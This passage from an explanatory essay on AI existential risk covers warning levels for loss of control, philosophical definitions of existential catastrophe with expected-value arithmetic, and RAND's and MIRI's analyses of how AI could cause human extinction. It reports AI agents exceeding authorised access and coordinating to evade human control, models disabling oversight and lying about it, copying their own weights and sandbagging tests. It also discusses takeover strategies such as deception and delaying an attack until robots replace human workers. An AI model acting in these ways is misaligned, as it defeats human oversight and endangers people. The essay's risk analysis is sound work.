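| 4 Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
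| 5 Emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The institute also sets a warning level at the point beyond which nobody can return an AI system to a safe state without destructive measures. Of all the warning levels, this one comes closest to irrecoverability, but it concerns the AI system rather than the society around it. A country might have to destroy a data centre to stop a rogue model and still be back to normal within a year.

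In February 2026, the institute declined to say which level the world had reached. But it reported that all seven indicators had already appeared in real use as well as in experiments, which rules out the lowest two levels. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, but it can't belong at level 1 because the agents attacked a real company. They clearly went beyond their authorised access, and they coordinated to get around human control, which the institute counts as a form of manipulation. These two indicators in the same case suggest level 3. Whether the case reaches level 4 depends on whether meeting one of that level's several conditions is enough, which its description leaves unclear.

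Five months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, an official could have looked up what level 3 meant but not what to do about it, because the table describes evidence and assigns no actions. In its July 2025 report, RAND divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment. It recommends that developers write and practise escalation protocols, that governments consider mandatory reporting, and that containment measures be fast and flexible. But its main recommendations don't supply the missing threshold for starting an emergency response.

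The two would work better together. A government could decide, for example, that level 2 requires a developer to share its logs, level 3 requires outside investigators, and level 4 brings in whoever has the authority to disconnect a data centre. It would probably want to put the serious measures fairly low on the scale. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices, and the institute warns that such systems may already be in use at scale by level 4. California's threshold is 50 casualties instead of 10 million for the same reason.

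A warning level does not measure damage. The Binance theft cost $6.3 billion, but it is weak evidence that people are losing control of AI, because people were in charge throughout. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less known damage but is much stronger evidence of losing control. An official with only a damage scale would have spent the autumn of 2026 on Binance, while one with only the warning levels might have missed the theft.

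## What makes a catastrophe existential

A damage scale and a set of warning levels are not enough to tell whether a disaster is existential. People define the word differently, and whether some disasters count depends on the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares the main definitions by testing each on examples, some far-fetched, to see whether it gives a sensible answer.

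### From extinction to lost value

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, starts with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species. This definition has two faults. First, humanity is bound to die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, and an ending after billions of good years would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Second, humans might evolve into a new species without any loss. Greaves cares about humans' unusual intelligence and sentience (ability to feel), which a successor species could share.

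The second candidate is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Case D is less simple under this definition than it looked on Bostrom's grid, because its description doesn't cover what the AI does after the last human dies. If the AI were sentient and went on to live well, the long-term loss might be fairly small. Greaves adds that even an AI that felt nothing could create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Killing eight billion people would still be monstrous, but whether it would also be existential depends on whether it matters who lives the good lives. The arithmetic below assumes that the AI in Case D leaves nothing of value behind.

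This definition is still too narrow, because it leaves out unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny. It can also misdate the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine an inescapable surveillance state that rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and everyone dies. If an existential catastrophe means extinction, it happens at the eruption, although humanity's hopes ended when the regime took over.

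The third candidate definition, which covers these cases, is that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever the world would lose if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. The difficulty is that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on everything that follows it. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children they have, and a century later one of their descendants founds a tyranny that never falls. Under this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe.

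Greaves finds this a little strange but not a reason to reject the definition. Walking past the stranger might just as easily have led to a tyranny, so nobody has a reason to stop helping people across roads. The better way to exclude the example is to count only losses that are reasonably predictable, which is close to defining the catastrophe by expected value. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the drownings were part of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, would also exclude extinction and permanent tyranny, because most of the loss in those cases comes in the centuries afterwards.

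### Expected value and potential

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in 2015 that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They wanted to account for a regime that takes over and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential, so we would be wrong to call the takeover existential if people later escaped, but excluding it would leave out the kind of event the concept is for.

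Suppose the chance of escape is 1% and escape would restore everything. If the future was worth 100 before the takeover, it is worth 1 afterwards, and the takeover was an existential catastrophe. If the last chance of escape then disappears, the value falls from 1 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe because all the remaining value is gone. If people do escape, the value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an "existential eucatastrophe", using Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

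Most writers define an existential catastrophe by lost potential. Convergence Analysis quotes the shortest version, Toby Ord's "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts these catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value.

Ord deliberately doesn't say how to measure potential, so Greaves tries three ways. If potential is the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing can destroy it. That future is still possible under a regime with a 1% chance of falling, and even after extinction, since physics allows an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation that puts humans back together. If potential is how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, permanent dictatorship no longer counts as an existential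 catastrophe, because this measure assumes the best possible policy, which people in a dictatorship won't follow. If potential is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability, it is just expected value.

### The test in numbers

Greaves writes the expected-value definition as a formula. An event is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given the event] > α × (E[V] − E[V given extinction])

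E[V] is the expected value of the future before we take the event into account. The left side is how much the event lowers E[V]. The bracket on the right is how much immediate, painless extinction would lower it, and α is the fraction of that loss an event must reach to count as existential. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

It is easiest to set the expected value of the future at 100 and extinction at 0. An event is then existential if it costs more than 50 points, or more than 90 on the stricter setting. For a collapse of civilisation, the results depend on the chance of recovery and on what happens without it:

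| Chance of full recovery | Value of the future without recovery | Expected value | Loss | Existential at α = 50%? | At α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 99 | 1 | No | No |
| 20% | 0 | 20 | 80 | Yes | No |
| 20% | 40 | 52 | 48 | No | No |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 95 | Yes | Yes |

The figures leave out the suffering during the collapse, which is terrible but small compared with a long future. In the third row, recovery is just as unlikely as in the second, but the collapse isn't existential because the survivors' descendants would still have fairly good lives. If humanity would recover from the deaths of 99% of people, as MacAskill thinks probable, a collapse could kill almost everyone without being existential.

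### Secret lock-in

The word "given" in the formula can mean two things, and Greaves uses an example called Secret lock-in to choose between them. In it, a dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the regime impossible to remove. Only the dictators' inner circle knows this, so everyone else may keep hoping until the end of humanity.

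Now suppose that people discover the truth. Intuitively, the discovery only reveals a catastrophe and isn't one itself. To test the formula against this intuition, suppose that people previously saw a 10% chance that the regime could never fall, which would make the future worth 0, and a 90% chance that it would fall, which would make the future worth 100. The expected value before the discovery is 90.

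Ordinary conditioning means discarding every possibility in which the discovery doesn't happen and reweighting the rest. People are much more likely to find convincing proof of a lock-in if the lock-in exists, so almost all the remaining possibilities are bad. The expected value falls from 90 to nearly 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves prefers a counterfactual method, which philosophers call imaging. It asks what would follow if the discovery happened, holding fixed everything the discovery couldn't cause. Finding proof doesn't make a regime permanent, so the chance of lock-in stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 90, and the loss is zero. In most of these imagined worlds, the proof is misleading. Similarly, pushing a barometer's needle down by hand won't cause a storm, even though a falling needle is good evidence of one. Greaves says that counting the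 discovery as a catastrophe would probably do no practical harm, but she would rather not.

Whether the takeover counts as existential depends on how we describe it. If we call it "a takeover", and our evidence gives takeovers a 10% chance of being permanent, it removes 10 points and fails the test. If we call it "a takeover that nobody can ever reverse", it removes all 100. Case C fits the second description because it is defined as permanent, but people living through its first day would only have evidence that a takeover had happened.

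Another approach avoids this problem by using objective chances instead of anyone's evidence. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and Greaves thinks there is a sense in which such a chance existed regardless of what anyone believed. On this approach, the takeover in Secret lock-in is existential as soon as the technology makes escape improbable. Greaves still leans towards using evidence, because the chance might differ depending on whether we use biology, psychology or political science, and it isn't obvious which to use.

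The choice between objective chances and evidence-based probabilities seems close. Objective chances deal better with past events. Once everyone knows that a takeover has happened, their evidence already includes it, so the evidence-based formula gives a loss of zero. Greaves responds by using the probabilities people had before the takeover.

### The four cases

Case A, the regional power cut, obviously fails the test, and Case D passes because the loss is extinction itself. Case B, the pandemic, also fails. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, the future would contain 100 trillion lives, and 400 million deaths would be 0.0004% of them. A shorter future would raise that share, but even if only people alive today counted, the deaths would be 5% of the loss from extinction, far below 50%.

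Case C, the takeover in which nobody dies, may or may not be existential, because its description doesn't say how good the future under AI rule would be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a bad outcome in which a misaligned AI preserves humans much as humans have preserved giant pandas, and otherwise creates a future of almost no value. But the paper also notes that a permanent dictator could make the world anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. If the future under AI rule is worth 5, Case C is existential on either setting of α. At 30, it is existential only if α is 50%, and at 70 it isn't existential on either setting. Above 100, the takeover would improve on what humanity could have expected without it.

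*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* defines these numbers using gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and extinction in a few hundred years is exactly as good as a guarantee of the worse one. With α at 50%, the takeover in Case C is existential if a coin toss between humanity's ordinary prospects and extinction would be better than certain AI rule. With α at 90%, it is existential if even a gamble with a 10% chance of those prospects and a 90% chance of extinction would be better. Many comfortable people would refuse both gambles. This is only weak evidence that Case C isn't existential, because people have a personal interest in not dying that has little to do with the value of the long-term future.

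Defining the loss by potential could change which catastrophes count as existential. Suppose that without the takeover humanity has a 30% chance of a wonderful future worth 1,000 and a 70% chance of one worth nothing, so the expected value is 300. If AI rule guarantees a future worth 200, the takeover reduces the expected value by a third, which isn't existential on Greaves's formula. But the value of the best future still open to humanity has fallen by 80%, and many people would call that a destruction of potential.

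Ord would probably be among them. According to Convergence Analysis, he holds that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child: nobody suffers at first, but the child's prospects may already be ruined. It is hard to say which verdict is better. Greaves's is more useful for deciding whether the takeover is worth preventing, since an unlikely chance of 1,000 is worth less than 1,000, but Ord's reflects what people would mourn.

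### What the size and length of a harm leave open

In these examples, the number of deaths doesn't determine whether an event is existential, since Case B kills 400 million people and isn't existential, while Case C kills nobody and may be. Duration doesn't determine it either without some idea of how long the future would otherwise be. A thousand-year dark age followed by a full recovery would take up 0.1% of a million-year future, but two-thirds of a 1,500-year one. Even a permanent harm can be too small to count as existential, such as one that leaves every later generation 5% worse off.

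Scale and duration can show that some catastrophes are not existential. A harm that is small relative to the whole future can't be existential, however shocking it is at the time. The prospect of a full recovery makes a harm easier to rule out, but only if the losses before that recovery are also small relative to the whole future.

The formula doesn't require an existential loss to be permanent, as Greaves shows with a deliberately unrealistic example. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century, more than the number expected to live after 2200, and tortures them all. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The suffering could easily outweigh the value of the rest of the future, so the event counts as existential under the formula even though it is over within a century.

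Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She accepts that a short harm might be as bad as a permanent one, but excludes that case because none of the dangers that people actually worry about is of this kind.

### A vague line through a range of losses

The choice between 50% and 90% for α is arbitrary, and it changed whether the second collapse in the table counted as existential. Greaves replies that the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way, so a precise threshold would misrepresent it. Ord also leaves the threshold vague, but he says very little of our potential remains after an existential catastrophe, which fits 90% better than 50%. The vagueness matters little if people also state the size of the loss. "This would destroy 80% of the expected value of the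 future" is more informative than "this is existential", and it doesn't depend on α.

Any yes-or-no category also hides differences of degree, and a sharper line wouldn't fix that. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse at every later time.

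Suppose that without the government, humanity has a 1% chance of extinction, and that the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and zero if it doesn't. The expected value is 99. With the government, humanity certainly survives, but the future is worth only 95. The government therefore prevents an expected loss of one point from extinction but causes a five-point loss in quality, for a net loss of four. Anyone who looked only at existential risk would still support it, because a 5% loss is far too small to be existential.

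The example challenges Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defends the principle by arguing that likely futures may fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, in which case the differences within each group hardly matter. He has also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares well or badly, so the future could end up with any fraction of its potential value.

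Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of survival, but the future if we survive is only 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would raise expected value from 8% to 10% of the best feasible value, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible while leaving the risk unchanged would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The inputs are open to doubt, and preventing a disaster may be much easier than perfecting a civilisation. But the calculation is a good reason not to treat existential risk as the only thing that matters for the long term. It is a weaker reason to drop the category, which Bostrom offered with Maxipok as a rule of thumb.

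### Whether extinction is the right yardstick

Greaves's formula measures every loss against extinction, so it works only if extinction is very bad. That follows easily from totalism (the view behind Bostrom's grid), which adds up the value of every life. It is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, because people who never exist can't be deprived of anything. Some people also think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better off without us.

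The formula gives absurd results for anyone who thinks extinction would be good. Suppose humanity's future is worth −100 because of the harm people do to animals, and extinction is worth 0. The bracket on the right is then −100, and with α at 50% an event is existential if its loss is greater than −50. A reform that improved the future by 10 points has a loss of −10, so it would count as an existential catastrophe, while extinction, with a loss of −100, would not.

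Greaves accepts that people with such views need a different yardstick. Someone worried about animals, for example, could measure losses against the value of human lives alone. She points out that these people would probably still want a word for outcomes such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. But they might well disagree about what to do. Rozendal (2019) argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that the value of reducing extinction risk depends partly on how we divide our confidence between totalism and asymmetric views, which give more weight to avoiding bad lives than to creating good ones.

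Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object more broadly to defining existential catastrophe by lost value at all. They argue that this ties the whole field to one group's ethics, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". As they read Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, just as it would if it died in a nuclear war. They doubt that most people would agree, and they cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

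The expected-value definition can avoid that result. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about, so someone who admires the billion-year society can give it a high value and not count it as a catastrophe. But somebody still has to supply the values, and Cremer and Kemp are right that the people who do so are a small and unusual group. Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of how good or bad those outcomes would be. This works well for extinction, which anyone can define without mentioning value, but less well for Case C. Researchers could describe a takeover in neutral terms, but they would need a view about value to explain why it belongs on the same list as extinction and a change of government doesn't.

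### Futures worse than extinction

A future full of misery would be worse than extinction. Researchers call the chance of such a future a suffering risk, or s-risk. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes a 2017 definition of an s-risk as a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. That definition was too broad, because a utopia spread across a galaxy could qualify if its enormous population had occasional headaches. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies these risks, now requires the suffering to be significant relative to the amount we should expect in the future anyway.

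Many s-risks are also existential risks. A stable global tyranny that kept billions of people in conditions like slavery, generation after generation, would be both. But not every s-risk is existential. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a universe that is one-quarter full of suffering and three-quarters full of happiness. If a unit of happiness cancels out a unit of suffering, the outcome is very good overall, despite the astronomical suffering, but if suffering counts for more than three times as much as happiness, it is worse than an empty universe.

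Greaves's formula can handle futures worse than extinction because a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose the future is worth 100 points without a catastrophe, 0 with extinction, and −300 if it is miserable. Extinction is then a loss of 100 points, and the miserable future is a loss of 400. Calling both "existential" hides this difference. An official who could remove either a 2% chance of extinction or a 1% chance of the miserable future should choose the second, which reduces the expected loss by 4 points instead of 2.

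There may also be no limit to how bad things could get. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which the whole solar system supports beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. It then imagines a technology that will either painlessly end this future before it begins or make it ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as below 10%, apparently by swapping the two outcomes.) Many people feel that making a paradise ten times larger would not make it ten times as good, but few would say the same about a hell. If the badness of a hell does grow in proportion to its size, the worst existential catastrophes could be many times worse than extinction.

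### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment as separate endpoints

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat existential catastrophes as a family of endpoints rather than the top of a single scale. They distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment by asking whether humans survive, whether civilisation keeps or can regain the capacity for a viable future, and whether people keep meaningful influence over its direction. A large, healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of a disaster with extraordinary mortality could still be able to recover. Case C is therefore a candidate for permanent disempowerment, and Case D reaches extinction. Case B, which causes mass deaths but leaves a functioning democracy, reaches none of the endpoints.

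Sienicki and Sienicki also disagree with the expected-value approach about how to treat the chance of recovery. Under Greaves's formula with α set at 50%, a collapse with a 20% chance of recovery is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if humanity later recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't make a collapse irreversible, so this one would reach their endpoint only if recovery had become impossible. Their usage is closer to ordinary speech and suits a historian, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing the collapse, because that person has only estimates to work with.

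Even with the endpoints named, deciding whether a catastrophe is existential requires value judgments. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as existential only if the loss of influence is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's potential, and they acknowledge that this depends partly on which kinds of influence matter. Case C therefore remains disputed, but the dispute is now clearly about the worth of self-government rather than the number of victims.

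Separate endpoints also make it harder to calculate the chance of avoiding them all. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these gives about a 50% chance of avoiding all three, but this is correct only if the outcomes are independent, which Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume. The chance is 70% if the bad outcomes overlap as much as possible and 40% if they never overlap.

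## Whether AI could cause human extinction

Extinction is the easiest existential outcome to recognise, because nobody has to judge how good life under permanent rule would be. It is also the hardest to reach, because a disaster could kill billions of people and still leave enough survivors to rebuild. Anyone who thinks AI could kill everybody therefore has to explain how the last few thousand people would die.

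*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the usual scenarios into those where people misuse AI or have accidents with it, and those where AI systems pursue goals that clash with human interests. Both kinds might involve the same pathogen or weapon, but in the second, survivors could face an AI system that is still trying to kill them.

### RAND's three cases

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer writes in Scientific American ("Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?") that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

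They chose three dangers that people often call existential and worked out how an AI might exploit each. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's verdicts:

| Case | Why some people would probably survive | What an AI would have to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too scattered | Overcome limits that the team found no plausible way around | Not an extinction threat |
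| Engineered pandemic | Some communities would isolate themselves | Reach those communities and kill them | Possible, likelihood unknown |
| Geoengineering | Ordinary warming would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles | Secretly organise the mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

In the worst nuclear case, an AI would launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. According to Vermeer, the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

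The team thought a pandemic could probably reach close to 100% lethality. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Rodriguez's estimate was less optimistic, but reducing humanity even to 8,000 people would require killing all but one person in a million.

Isolation is an even bigger obstacle to extinction than a disease's limited lethality. A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave about 8 million survivors if 0.1% of people never caught it. RAND's scenario therefore needs an AI that keeps acting after the pandemic has done most of its damage.

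Causing human extinction through geoengineering would take a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gas, which is less than the plastic people make each year but still an enormous amount to produce in secret. People could stop production by closing the factories, if they found them in time. Reversing the warming would be much harder, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years.

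Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had four things: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer calls the task immensely challenging and says an AI could not do it by accident, but he also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

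### How much three cases can show

In a critical reply, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to these three methods. The Observatory also doubted that people can predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are.

Whether examining only three methods is a flaw depends on which of RAND's claims we consider. The hypothesis was that no extinction scenario exists, which a single good example would refute but any number of failed examples would not prove. Examining three methods was therefore a reasonable way to search for a counterexample, and the team may have found one in geoengineering, which they called "a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

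The small number of cases is a bigger problem for Vermeer's general conclusions. He claims that any AI without all four capabilities would fail, but three cases can't support a claim about every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. RAND's report also mentions that an attacker might combine methods, in which case each would need to cause less harm.

The Observatory's position also has a weakness, because its supporters can answer any obstacle by saying that a smarter AI would find another way, and nobody can test a method that hasn't been described. RAND has shown that three known methods would be very difficult to carry through to extinction. An unknown method might be easier, but it would still have to work against people who are scattered across the planet and trying to survive.

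### Taking control first

The Observatory's more important objection is that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone at once. Conquerors usually show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, then rule the people who are left. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. The deaths amounted to about 0.01% of the population. At the same rate, taking over the world would kill about a million people.

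Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. Isolated communities would no longer be much of an obstacle, because the AI could spend centuries finding them.

An AI that took control first would also not need, at least to begin with, to meet RAND's requirement that it can survive without people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, describes one speaker's argument that superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can survive without human infrastructure, so some people would outlive it if civilisation collapsed. This is a good reason to expect an AI that attacked early to fail. But an AI that waited could keep people alive to run the power stations and build the robots that would replace them, and its dependence on people would protect them only until those robots could take over.

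The Dutch surrender is a favourable example for the Observatory. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died in the five-day campaign, and counting them roughly triples the ratio. Other countries suffered far heavier losses without surrendering. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941. The Soviet Union won the war despite losing about 27 million people, around 14% of its population. An AI that sought control of the whole world would have to subdue the countries that resisted hardest as well as the ones that gave up quickly.

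The Dutch also surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could punish anyone who resisted. An AI running in a data centre would need an equivalent force, such as weapons it controlled or people willing to fight for it, and a way to survive its opponents cutting off the electricity. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them. That might work for many tasks, but hired people can change sides once they realise who is paying them.

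People also surrender because they expect to live. If they believed an AI meant to kill them all, they would gain little by giving up, so the AI would have to hide its intention or form it after they surrendered.

The occupation that followed supports the Observatory better than the surrender does. The occupiers murdered more than 100,000 Dutch Jews, about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population. They relied on a thorough population register and the cooperation of Dutch officials, which they could use only because they controlled the country. But the occupation ended after five years, when outside armies defeated Germany. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no such enemies, unless there were rival AIs.

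Another difficulty is that "loss of control" can mean either that people no longer control an AI system or that the system has gained control of them. The first can happen without the second. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It adds that researchers have described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms. The Observatory's argument does not cover that path, because it starts with an AI that already has power over people.

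Even then, extinction might not follow. Suppose that in each year of AI rule there is a 0.1% chance that the AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that people regain control. The chance that extinction comes first is about 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9%. If people can never regain control and the 0.1% chance never falls, extinction eventually becomes practically certain. But if the AI has a stable goal of keeping people alive, the yearly chance might stay close to zero forever. A permanent takeover could be existential even without extinction, as Case C may be. Whether it leads to extinction depends mostly on the AI's goals, a question RAND set aside.

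### Extinction as a side effect

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to intervene, is much more pessimistic. Its *The Problem* (2024) says that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

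MIRI argues, first, that AI won't stop at human ability. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes only requires connecting more chips. Second, a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, since carrying out a long and difficult project means steering towards a result and getting round obstacles. Third, the goals would very probably be wrong, because developers can shape a system's behaviour but can't choose exactly which goals it ends up with.

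The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill us. The same essay, reposted as *The problem* (2025), argues that people could not survive in most of the states of the world a superintelligence might aim for, so not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. People need breathable air, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI would have no reason to preserve these unless its goals gave it one.

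If MIRI is right, RAND's first requirement is mistaken, because an AI could cause extinction without having that objective. As a rough illustration, suppose an AI that was only trying to make things ran its factories on nuclear fusion and doubled its energy use every year, starting from the 20 or so terawatts that people use today. After about 13 years, the factories would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, which is about 120,000 terawatts. The average temperature would be more than 50 °C higher, and nobody would survive.

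Thirteen years of doubling is an extreme assumption, and an AI might prefer a cooler planet for its machines. RAND also argues that anyone trying to cause extinction by heating the planet would have to hide it from human observers. This is convincing while people can still close the factories, but an AI that had already taken control would not need to hide it.

One speaker in *Why They Disagree* argues that the Earth doesn't have enough energy and materials for a runaway AI. There is probably enough energy, since the planet absorbs about 6,000 times as much power as people use, but materials might be a real limit.

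A Lawfare review of the book gives a more serious sceptical answer. It argues that the risk depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

A sceptic of MIRI's argument about alignment can object that even if most possible goals are lethal, developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. Developers train models on human writing and correct behaviour they dislike, which should make some goals far more likely than others. Engineers similarly build aeroplanes that fly, although most possible arrangements of the parts wouldn't. MIRI's supporters can reply that engineers learned to do this through many crashes, whereas people might not survive their first serious failure with a superintelligence.

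That reply assumes that developers won't learn enough from earlier failures, which is the subject of Lawfare's third question. Weaker systems might misbehave in ways that frighten governments into acting, or they might help people monitor and defend against stronger ones. Even a very intelligent AI would also need factories, experiments and time, and it would have to get them while people could still interfere.

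The argument is strongest as a conditional. If a system were far more capable than all of humanity and didn't care whether people lived, it would be extremely dangerous, and RAND's three cases don't show otherwise. MIRI's confidence is harder to justify because all four steps have to hold. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, would put the chance of extinction from building such a system at 41%. That seems lower than MIRI's estimate, but it would still be an intolerable risk.

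### What present systems can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. It gives three conditions for a loss of control: an AI must be able to undermine human control, inclined to do so, and deployed where it has the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI that can rent computers has more opportunity to copy itself than a customer service chatbot.

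Much of the evidence for the first two conditions came from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In one study, a model copied what it was told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to new servers. But models couldn't reliably complete key steps towards copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers. They also failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress.

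The report used evidence from before December 2025, and part of its assessment is now out of date. It said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Since the Hugging Face break-in, such behaviour is also no longer limited to simple laboratory forms.

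The break-in is evidence about all three conditions, but the agents fell well short of RAND's four requirements. They don't seem to have aimed to harm people, and nothing in the incident suggests they could have kept power stations or chip factories running. Two months later, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could cause such a disaster.

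Tests are also becoming less reassuring. The 2026 report notes that models can often tell when someone is testing them, and that in some experiments they scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model that fails a test of dangerous abilities may lack those abilities, or it may have recognised the test and held back. The Hugging Face agents are better evidence of what models can do because they acted against a real target.

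### When people start the disaster

Misuse doesn't require an AI that has its own aims or can survive alone, so it could cause a catastrophe much sooner but is less likely to end in extinction.

Nuclear war is one way AI might cause human extinction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to be able to strike back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could weaken this expectation by making it easier to locate an opponent's nuclear weapons, and that autonomous weapons might destroy them or their command systems very quickly. A government that feared losing its weapons might be tempted to use them first. AI advice to military leaders could also make a major war more likely.

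AI would mainly affect how likely a nuclear war is, not how destructive the bombs are, so RAND's conclusion that some people would survive one still applies. The Observatory finds that conclusion "hardly comforting" and points out that RAND itself took seriously the possibility that an AI could gain control of the weapons or deceive the people who can order a launch. Either could lead to a global catastrophe.

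AI might have a greater effect on pandemics, because it could help someone design a worse pathogen as well as make an attack more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which one model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Even with the model's help, a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill to build a biological weapon. Studies of how much AI helps people with related but harmless tasks had given mixed results. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

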